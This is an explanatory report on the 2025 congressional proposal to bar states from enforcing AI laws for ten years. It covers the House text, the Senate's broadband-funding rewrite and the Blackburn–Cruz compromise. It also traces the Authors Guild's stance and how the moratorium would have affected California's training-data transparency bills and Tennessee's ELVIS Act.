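# The Authors Guild and the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years

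## What the House passed in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The clause, Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, became known as the moratorium. The Senate struck it on 1 July 2025, so it never took effect. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the Senate's decision a clear rejection of the federal effort. Writers, musicians and actors were among the moratorium's opponents, and one of their coalitions, the Human Artistry Campaign, lists the Authors Guild as a member.

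The Authors Guild is a New York association for published writers that dates from 1912. On its *Press* page, it describes itself as the oldest and largest of its kind in the country. It had 17,472 members on 5 March 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its lawyers review members' contracts, and it sues over book bans and copyright. Above all, it wants AI developers to ask permission before they use a writer's work, pay for it, and disclose what they used. According to its FAQ, it also wants labels on machine-made text and a federal right of publicity, which would let people control how others exploit their name or identity. In March 2025, two months before the House vote, it asked the White House to support a law requiring AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on and where they had got them. The Guild does not object to AI as such, or to writers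 who use it as a tool.

### Preemption and the budget route

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, a principle called preemption. Congress often preempts state laws by replacing them with a national standard. But the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI rules without setting any federal rules in their place.

House Republicans put the proposal in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate without facing a filibuster, the tactic of refusing to let debate end. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to get past one. The budget bill used reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for changes to taxes, mandatory spending and the debt limit. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that senators cannot filibuster a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority can pass it. Debate stops after 20 hours,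 according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass the whole package without any Democratic votes.

The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits that shortcut. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that the rule keeps out of a reconciliation bill anything "extraneous" to the budget instructions that the committees received. Of the rule's several tests, the one that threatened the moratorium most directly appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order Limiting the Contents of Reconciliation Legislation*. Under that test, a provision fails if its effect on spending or revenue is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary parts. Any senator may object. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser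 on procedure, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) from the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure. A successful objection removes only the offending passage from the bill.

Section 43201 first gives the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, then sets out the moratorium on state enforcement. The Markup, in *Congress moves to cut off states’ AI regulations* (2025), reported that Republicans might present limits on state regulation as essential to carrying out the spending. That connection was weak, because the money was for the federal government's own systems, while the moratorium covered state rules on products that the federal government might never buy.

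### From committee to the House floor

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on 11 May 2025 and approved its part of the budget bill on 14 May, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, dates the committee's vote to 13 May, when the session opened. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, that the clause surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

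Lawmakers changed the wording before the floor vote, and many news stories from that month quote the older version. A comparative print from the U.S. Congress compares the committee's text with a later version. The committee's text barred enforcement of any law "regulating" AI. The revision changed this to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", confined the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", and added an exemption for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the whole moratorium, but the House Rules Committee voted the attempt down.

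The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The margin is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill was more than a thousand pages long and also included tax cuts, immigration measures and spending changes.

### What Section 43201(c) barred

The operative sentence in the U.S. Congress' *HR 1* (2025) begins "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", so it covered cities and counties as well as states. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but officials could not have enforced them. It is less clear whether a private person could have sued under such a law, because a private plaintiff is not a state. But the bill lists "civil liability" among the burdens that disqualified a law from the main exemption, which suggests that it was meant to stop those suits too.

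The ten years were to run from "the date of the enactment of this Act", with no grace period and no exception for existing laws. A bill signed in July 2025 would have suspended existing statutes immediately, until July 2035. The ban would not have ended early if Congress had failed to legislate in the meantime.

The House-passed text also limited the ban to laws "of that State" or of its subdivisions, words missing from the version in the comparative print. State attorneys general enforce some federal statutes, and with the added words the ban did not apply to that enforcement.

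The ban's reach depended on three definitions. An AI model was a software component that uses AI technology and "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs, which includes any large language model. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a product with one AI feature counted. The broadest term, "automated decision system", covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

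That last definition did not require any AI, so a credit score from an ordinary statistical formula would satisfy it. The law firm Goodwin, in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), expected the moratorium to affect the oversight of finance, insurance, education and healthcare. Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP that the law's rules on profiling consumers would probably be blocked even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, a lawyer and former Oklahoma legislator, doubted that the moratorium would cover privacy laws and foresaw "a big legal fight" over any attempt to apply it to them.

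### Which laws it spared

Paragraph (2) listed what states could still enforce. Most of it protected laws friendly to AI, and a law had to meet three conditions together:

- Its "primary purpose and effect" had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that helped its adoption.
- It could not impose any substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax. Requirements under federal law were an exception. So were those in a generally applicable law, one that treats AI like any other technology, provided that comparable non-AI systems bore them in the same manner.
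- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for other systems that do comparable work.

Because the bill joined these conditions with "and", a law had to meet all of them. Read literally, the bill would not exempt a state statute against consumer fraud, even though such a statute treats AI like everything else and so seems to fit the exception for generally applicable laws. The statute fails the opening condition because it was not written to promote AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium, nonetheless assured a House subcommittee that states would be free to use consumer-protection laws that do not target AI.

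A court could also have reached Obernolte's result by holding that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI models and so falls outside the ban. The free-market R Street Institute, which supported the moratorium, thought this plausible. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* cites the presumption against preemption, the courts' habit of reading unclear federal statutes in favour of state law, and suggests that judges might limit the ban to laws directly about AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, was less comfortable. Kak told The Markup that one could reasonably read an exception as saving state privacy law, but that nobody could count on the courts to agree when the rest of the moratorium was so sweeping. States would have had to wait for court rulings to learn which of their laws the ban covered.

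The other exemption let states enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". States could still prosecute people over AI-generated abuse images, for instance, but the exemption did not cover laws whose only remedies were civil, such as a fine from a regulator or a claim for damages.

### The case for a pause

Supporters first pointed to the number of bills. On 9 June 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many other business associations wrote to the Senate's leaders that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year. The campaign came from companies that use AI as well as companies that build it. Only six signatories were national bodies, including the Chamber itself, the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, and nearly all the rest were state and local chambers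 of commerce.

The associations' best argument was about spillover. A company that sells one product nationwide will tend to build it to satisfy the strictest state, so people in a state that chose not to regulate still get the restricted version. On this view, a handful of legislatures would set policy for the country, and only Congress could prevent it. The associations also stressed that small firms cannot afford lawyers to follow dozens of regimes. They cited a Chamber report in which 25% of small-business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. But that figure dates from September 2024, and legal worries about AI can have many causes besides conflicting state rules.

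Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* that Adam Thierer of R Street told the House subcommittee on 21 May that contradictory regulation would hurt "little tech" most and that a pause would give innovators "some breathing space". Thierer had proposed a moratorium the year before. Sean Heather of the US Chamber told the same hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. Representative Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, also spoke against the patchwork of state laws, and Ted Cruz of Texas supported the moratorium in the Senate.

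Obernolte also made a political argument for the moratorium, independent of compliance costs. He said state legislatures that had written their own privacy laws felt "a creative ownership" over them and had resisted a federal privacy law for that reason. If fifty states passed their own AI laws first, Congress would meet the same resistance. A moratorium would block state AI laws until Congress acted.

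Supporters of the moratorium also cited foreign competition, above all with China. They argued that a developer that spends money and engineering time on many sets of domestic rules has less of both for competing with foreign rivals that answer to a single government. ARI (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarized this argument as saying that preemption would in principle leave American firms free to compete with "international competitors". At the House hearing, the moratorium's defenders spoke of keeping American dominance in AI. The associations' letter does not mention China, as its signatories were concerned with costs at home.

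### The reply

Opponents answered that companies had coped with differing state laws before. Walke pointed out that most companies could already comply with existing data-privacy laws. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the patchwork of state privacy laws "not ideal" but said it had become "manageable" because the statutes share concepts and provisions. He did not expect the same of AI. He said some AI bills reached into "fundamental national security questions" and that a patchwork of rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging". The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether state AI laws would come to resemble one another, which nobody could know in mid-2025. The 1,000 bills do not settle the question, because states enact only a fraction of the bills their legislators introduce.

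The stronger objection was that the moratorium would block state laws without replacing them. Tom Kemp, who heads California's privacy agency, told the IAPP that "there's nothing to fall back on" and that the moratorium "actually reduces rights that people currently have". Kemp wanted high federal minimum standards that states could build on. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, doubted that Congress could pass anything so technical soon. On 3 June, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state lawmakers, along with one independent, signed a letter opposing the moratorium.

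The lack of a deadline for Congress also weakens Obernolte's argument. Ten years of relief from state rules would have removed much of the industry's reason to want a federal law, even though the pause might have made one easier to write by keeping competing state frameworks from becoming established. Given their own aims, supporters could more easily have defended a shorter moratorium, or one that depended on Congress passing a standard.

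### Why copyright stayed outside

The moratorium would not have affected the Guild's best-known dispute with AI companies, which is over copyright. Copyright is federal law, and the moratorium covered only the laws of states and their subdivisions. Authors who say a developer copied their books without permission sue under a federal statute in federal court. The Guild and 17 fiction writers did this in September 2023, when they brought a class action against OpenAI in New York. That case, which the Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence* page follows, could have gone ahead unchanged if the moratorium had become law.

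Creators stood to lose state-law protections, including disclosure rules. Developers seldom publish full lists of their training material, and a writer who cannot find out whether a model was trained on her book has trouble bringing even a strong copyright claim. Training-data transparency laws, such as the California measures that the Guild sponsored, address that problem. They also require documentation specifically from AI developers, which is close to the centre of what Section 43201(c) would have forbidden.

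The other part was voice and likeness. Copyright protects a recording or a text, but not the sound of a narrator's voice or the use of a writer's name. Those are protected mainly by state laws, including older right-of-publicity laws and newer ones on digital replicas (computer-made imitations of a real person), such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. An older law that never singles out AI had a fair chance of surviving in court, while a civil law written specifically against AI imitations had very little chance.

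## The creators' case and the Guild's part in it

Creators' organisations took their objections to the Senate the day after the House vote. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) is a letter of 23 May to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Republican and Democratic Senate leaders. Thirty-three of the campaign's members signed it. They called developments in AI "exciting" and asked the leaders to reconsider the moratorium.

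### The campaign's arguments

The signatories said the bill would wipe dozens of state laws "off the books" and endanger protections against AI deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. They did not mention the exemption for criminal penalties, which would have let states keep prosecuting some deepfake makers. The warning was still sound for performers, because an audiobook narrator whose voice a company has cloned usually wants the company to stop and to pay, and the exemption did not cover those civil remedies.

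The argument closest to writers' interests was about disclosure. The signatories wrote that without state laws on training-data transparency, it would be "difficult or impossible to prove this theft has occurred". They added that a recent Copyright Office report had found many forms of this copying illegal under existing federal law. That report was a preliminary draft, and within five weeks two federal judges had ruled that, on the facts before them, copyright law permitted training on books as fair use.

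The signatories' remaining objection was that Congress offered nothing in exchange for blocking state laws. They accepted that some rights should not depend on where a person lives, and that a uniform standard gives developers predictability. But they argued that Congress typically sets a federal minimum before it overrides state rules, and that this bill set none. The campaign could therefore still support a later federal law that overrode state ones, as long as it protected artists.

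### Who signed

Well over half of the signatories came from the music business, including the Recording Academy, the American Federation of Musicians and the Songwriters Guild of America. Actors were represented by SAG-AFTRA, the union for film, television and radio performers, and by Actors' Equity and the National Association of Voice Actors. Groups representing stage and film crews, choreographers and artist managers also signed. The only signatories from the book world were the Association of American Literary Agents and the Association of Writers & Writing Programs; the Authors Guild did not sign.

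The Guild also did not sign a much broader letter to the Senate on 25 June, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). More than a hundred organisations did, including Actors' Equity and the musicians' federation. They extended the disclosure argument from creators to regulators, arguing that if states could not require transparency about AI systems, officials would often lack the information to enforce even general laws on discrimination or injury.

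The Dramatists Guild, which represents playwrights, composers and lyricists, does not appear in either letter, but it also campaigned against the moratorium. Its *Action Alert Oppose AI Moratorium One Big Beautiful Bill Act* passed on a request from the Society of Composers & Lyricists for members to press their senators to remove the provision. The request focused on voice and likeness cloning, and gave Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of what creators would lose.

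The NewsGuild, a union of journalists and other news workers, also opposed the moratorium. In a letter to senators on 26 June, its president, Schleuss (2025), compared state laws to the union's contracts, which already set terms for using AI at work. Schleuss argued that states could likewise try different ways to bring AI safely into daily life, and that the moratorium would end those attempts. The letter asked senators to vote for any amendment that removed the moratorium and, going further than the campaign's letter, to vote against the whole budget bill if it stayed in.

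### What the Guild did

The Authors Guild's main public accounts of its work do not mention the moratorium. The advocacy log on its AI page has no entry on it, and its 2025 annual report does not discuss it. None of the nine press releases listed in the report is about the moratorium, and the only one issued between the House and Senate votes announced a grant for the Guild's archives.

In a letter to members in the Guild's spring–summer 2025 bulletin, chief executive Mary Rasenberger wrote that there had "not been much federal legislative activity on AI this Congress" (Authors Guild, 2025). The letter mentions a petition that reached Congress around 20 May, so Rasenberger was probably writing close to the House vote or after it. The exception Rasenberger named was the TRAIN Act, a federal bill that would require AI companies to disclose whether they had trained on an author's work. Rasenberger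 may have meant only bills about copyright, but the sentence suggests that the moratorium was not a top concern for the Guild.

The Guild had other urgent business that spring. On 12 May it announced a class action over cancelled federal humanities grants. It was also organising the petition against the dismissal of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. Its AI log for June covers two court rulings on AI training, in authors' cases against Anthropic and Meta, both issued in the last ten days before the Senate vote.

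None of this proves that the Guild did nothing. The log is clearly incomplete, since its headings name neither of the two California bills that the Guild says it sponsored. According to the annual report, the Guild also regularly issues statements and comments to the media beyond its press releases, and its newsletter reaches 32,000 people. Staff could have raised the moratorium in those statements or the newsletter, or privately with congressional offices. The Guild also belonged to a coalition that opposed the provision, although membership alone does not show that it helped write or approved the letter.

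The Guild had good reason to oppose the moratorium, because it was lobbying for state AI laws at the time. According to its annual report, it worked in coalitions with SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Concept Art Association, which speaks for illustrators and other artists in film and games, to press state governments for rules on AI training and transparency. The Guild was also supporting transparency bills in Washington state and New York. The two performers' organisations signed the letter of 23 May, but the Guild and the Concept Art Association did not.

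But the Guild does not favour state regulation in general. In the same year it lobbied against bills in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C., that would have restricted the terms on which publishers license ebooks to libraries. It argued partly that such laws invite "a patchwork of conflicting state rules". Business groups made the same complaint about state AI laws when arguing for the moratorium. The Guild was interested in particular state laws, and the clearest examples are in California.

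### AB 2013 under the House text

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is California's training-data transparency law. The Guild describes itself as a sponsor of the bill, which in California means an outside group that promotes a bill while a legislator carries it. The Transparency Coalition (2024) reported that the Guild, SAG-AFTRA, the National Music Publishers Association and others urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill in September 2024. Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) on 28 September, four days after the coalition released its letter.

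The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post documentation about the training data on their websites, including a high-level summary of the datasets. They must say whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or comes entirely from the public domain. In *California’s AB 2013*, Tene reads "data" broadly, as any item used in training, including copyrightable works.

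The House ban would have covered any chatbot sold nationwide. Its text listed documentation and data handling among the substantive requirements that states could not impose on AI, so its drafters evidently saw such duties as regulation. California could have argued that AB 2013 regulates what a company puts on its website and not the model, but that argument looks weak given the House text.

AB 2013 would then have needed an exemption. The law fails two of the three conditions for the main one:

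- **Purpose.** AB 2013 exists to inform people about training data and adds a duty for developers, so it was not written to promote AI. That failure alone would have ruled out the exemption.
- **Requirements.** AB 2013 imposes a documentation duty that federal law does not. It cannot pass as a generally applicable law either. As the law firm Pillsbury explains in Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, it applies only to generative AI, so the maker of an ordinary database has no comparable duty.
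- **Fees.** AB 2013 charges no fee and demands no bond, so this condition causes no difficulty.

The separate exemption for criminal penalties would not have helped. AB 2013 belongs to California's Civil Code and makes nothing a crime.

President Trump signed the budget act on 4 July 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Had the act kept the House's moratorium, California could not have enforced AB 2013 until July 2035, nine and a half years after the law's start date. Until then, developers could have chosen whether to publish their summaries.

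### AB 412 and its failure in California

AB 412, the Guild's other California bill, would have let a novelist find out whether a developer had used a particular novel, which AB 2013 does not do. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the Guild, SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors as co-sponsors. At that stage, the bill would have required developers to document the registered copyrighted works in their training data and either publish the list or answer requests from copyright owners.

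The Assembly passed AB 412 on 12 May 2025 by 45 votes to 16, the day after the House committee in Washington released the moratorium. The Open Markets Institute's *Center for Journalism and Liberty at Open Markets Applauds California Assembly’s Passing* welcomed the vote and warned that House Republicans' proposal threatened state protections. AB 412 would have fared no better than AB 2013 under the House text, because it singled out generative AI and relied on civil lawsuits for enforcement.

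Industry groups argued that developers could not comply with the bill. They said that no reliable database links works to their current owners, and that developers clean, divide and convert their data before training, so a file in a dataset may no longer match the owner's copy. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports these objections and the reply from the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill. The coalition said that engineers had used digital fingerprints to match text, images and sound for about 30 years, and that competent developers keep records of their data in any case.

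In June 2026, Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill, replacing the duty to catalogue every registered work with a duty to answer owners' requests. An owner would submit proof of identity and copyright registration numbers through the developer's website. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data, including for near-copies, and send the owner a list of any of their works it found. Owners could make one request per model each quarter. If a developer did not answer, an owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, and each day of delay counted as a new violation. A further amendment gave developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

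By then the Guild was no longer listed as a sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) names only the other three organisations, and the privacy committee's list of supporters omits the Guild too. The reason is unclear, because the Guild's annual report, published that spring, still included AB 412 among the bills it had sponsored.

AB 412 also faced a preemption problem unrelated to the moratorium. The federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the bill would survive that test because it did not forbid training or require payment for it. They were less sure about opponents' argument that a state disclosure scheme would conflict with federal law, which already lets copyright owners subpoena information before a lawsuit in certain situations.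 The federal appeals court for California has not set a clear test for such conflicts.

AB 412, the more useful of the Guild's two disclosure measures, passed both policy committees in the California Senate, but the appropriations committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill. AB 412 failed more than a year after the US Senate had removed the moratorium.

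### What disclosure would prove

The campaign's claim that copying would be "difficult or impossible to prove" without state disclosure laws is too strong for authors already in court, some of whom have found evidence without such laws. Three authors learned through their suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors learned that Meta had tried to license books, found it harder than expected and turned to pirate libraries with Mark Zuckerberg's approval.

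Proof of copying did not decide those cases either. Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books. It won because its use was fair on the evidence before the court, and the judge said the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-generated works would dilute the market for theirs. A list of training data would not have supplied that evidence. In *Bartz*, the judge held that training was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Under AB 412, owners would have received a list of their works, but developers would not have had to say where they got the copies.

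Disclosure would matter most before a lawsuit begins. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote, with slight overstatement, that suing was the only way for owners to learn whether a developer had used a specific work. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a searchable database of pirated books used in AI training, and the Guild told affected members what they could do. Authors can also search the list of works in the Anthropic settlement, but it has only about 500,000 books, and neither source helps with a developer whose data has never leaked or come before a court.

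Lawsuits are also slow. In the Guild's 2023 suit against OpenAI, the exchange of evidence ended only in mid-2026, and the Guild expects a ruling on the main legal questions in early 2027. Courts can keep evidence sealed in the meantime. Briefs on what OpenAI and Microsoft executives knew about the use of pirated books became public only in September 2026.

Authors with famous books and a class action behind them can wait, but creators whose work few people know are in a harder position. A copyright owner without direct evidence of copying must show that the developer had access to the original in order to prove that a similar AI output infringes. Wide circulation can establish access to a bestseller, but an obscure writer or illustrator would have to find the work in the training data. The committee's staff described the lawsuit needed to do that as "prohibitively expensive". AB 412 would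 have let owners take that first step by submitting a request through a website.

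## How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In June 2025 Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium so that it could stay in the budget bill. The House version would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws. On 5 June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that replaced the ban with a condition on federal funding. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that it offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure on the condition that they pause state and local AI regulation. The pause would still have lasted ten years.

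### A condition on broadband money

Cruz needed the change because the Byrd rule restricts reconciliation bills to budget matters. A flat ban on enforcing state laws spends no federal money, while a condition on a grant at least affects who receives some. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explained that the House wording would probably have broken the rule. A senator had given notice on 3 June of a point of order against the moratorium, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that backed Cruz, was open about the purpose of the new wording, praising the committee for "threading the budgetary needle on AI preemption" in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

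The new $500 million would have gone through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service to places that lack it, and would have increased that fund by about 1.2%. A later draft set aside $25 million of the new money for the federal government to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. Sources told Axios (2025) that this set-aside helped the provision through the Byrd rule review, because it gave parts of the section a small budget estimate of their own. The parliamentarian cleared the provision on 21 June.

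If the condition applied only to the new money, a state could have kept its AI laws by turning the money down. California, for example, could have refused its share and kept enforcing AB 2013, its training-data transparency law. An equal split of the $500 million among fifty states would give each $10 million, which a large state could easily do without. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) told Senate leaders on 30 June that many states with AI laws would probably opt out, leaving in place the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters wanted to end. The moratorium could have covered nearly the whole country only if states also stood to lose the broadband money they had already won.

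### The dispute over older grants

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that they did. The Commerce Department had already "obligated" the $42.45 billion, or legally committed it to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell pointed out that the draft blocked obligations under "this section", which she took to mean the entire BEAD statute. On this reading, a state would have had to certify that it was not enforcing AI laws before it could pay any builder. The department could also have withdrawn the grant of a state that refused, and attached the moratorium when it reissued the money.

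Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD grant and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. She said Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law to use the grant, even if it never asked for any of the new money.

Cruz's side denied this. When the committee published a revised draft on 25 June, it renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and described it in a press release as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025) that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition reached only the new $500 million. But the same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have handed out the money, posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end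 "the chaos of 50 different state laws", neither of which it could have done if states were free to decline the condition.

Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI thought Cantwell had the better reading of the draft. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. Their other objection, which had received less attention, concerned the draft's statement that a participating state could not "enforce" its AI laws. Courts have let private companies rely on similar wording in other federal statutes, so an AI company could have sued to block a state law or raised the moratorium as a defence. Arnold and Bullock argued that giving outsiders these rights was not a genuine term of a grant, and so broke the Byrd rule.

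The parliamentarian reopened her review, and senators said on 26 June that she wanted the provision rewritten, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called the new review "unusual but wonderful". The next day she ruled that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Cruz declared the issue "settled". Opponents now had to win a floor vote, for which they needed every Democrat and four Republicans, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

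The argument over BEAD continued even so. Under the last draft, only states that took the new money had to accept the pause, but the department could withdraw older grants from a state that took the money and then broke the pause. Cruz's office did not dispute this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). A state that took $10 million might have risked losing hundreds of millions. Cantwell now argued that Lutnick could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans without it. That argument was weaker than her earlier one because it depended on how Lutnick would use his discretion rather than on what the draft required.

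### Opposition from the states

State officials of both parties opposed the moratorium throughout June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell, counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who became central to the moratorium's defeat, counted 37 attorneys general. Cantwell's side also cited the state lawmakers' letter of 3 June, but counted only 260 signatories.

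The governors' letter mattered particularly because Democrats could not remove the provision without Republican votes. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Donald Trump's press secretary, organised it in the last full week of June. In a letter to senators for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025) listed the governors' states, including Tennessee, and quoted their request that Congress let states act as "laboratories of democracy". The governors mainly objected that Congress was taking away their power to protect residents and had not held a proper public debate about it.

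In an excerpt in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the state lawmakers listed "defending artists and creators" among the purposes of the laws at risk, along with protecting patients and setting rules for government purchases of AI.

Outside government, 140 civil-society organisations signed a letter against the moratorium, and the Teamsters union and the AI company Anthropic also opposed it. Conservatives were split. The Club for Growth and Americans for Prosperity supported Cruz, while the Heritage Foundation objected that the plan offered "no federal safeguards" to replace the state ones. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line Republicans, told Republican senators on 9 June that states should remain free to regulate AI while Congress was still studying it.

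### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a large music industry, and was an early opponent of the moratorium. On 18 June she appeared with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington to argue against it. Her main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. Cruz told Privacy Daily that the moratorium "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was trying to get Blackburn and Cruz to agree.

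They announced a deal on Sunday, 29 June. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published the text as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million. It also specified which generally applicable laws a participating state could still enforce, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the "protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". But these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

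Unlike the House bill, the compromise did not require a law to promote AI in order to count as generally applicable, so an ordinary fraud statute could qualify for exemption more easily. But the compromise left out the House bill's exemption for laws with criminal penalties.

The compromise offered nothing to writers who wanted to know whether AI companies had used their books. It protected documentation rules only where they were needed to enforce laws on likeness and the other listed subjects. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* listed AB 2013 first among the AI governance laws that the deal would override. A state that accepted the money would have had to suspend such a law for five years.

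### Would the ELVIS Act have survived?

Suppose Tennessee had taken a share of the $500 million, and an AI company then released a song in a cloned Nashville singer's voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would make the company liable. The company would reply that the state had agreed not to enforce laws regulating AI, and the court would have to decide whether the act was exempt.

The singer could point out that the exemption named laws protecting a person's voice. The company would answer that the law also had to avoid a disproportionate burden on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought the company would probably win. They reasoned that nearly all of the ELVIS Act's burden falls on AI companies because it is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and what they produce. The privacy group EPIC (2025) made the same objection, as did the coalition of over 130 organisations, which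 wrote that such laws burden AI "by design".

The singer's best reply was that the phrase about burdens applied only to common law, because it came at the end of a long list, directly after the words "a body of common law", and a court might have agreed. Arnold and Bullock rejected this reading because a comma separated the phrase from the list, which suggested that it applied to every item. They added that common law, being general, is the least likely item to burden AI disproportionately, so applying the phrase to it alone would have made little sense.

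A judge might still have hesitated to rule that Congress had exempted voice-protection laws by name and overridden the best-known one in the same sentence. The critics had a stronger case when they predicted lawsuits. A singer would have had to win an argument about federal law before the court considered whether the company had copied her voice, and a well-funded defendant could have made that slow and expensive.

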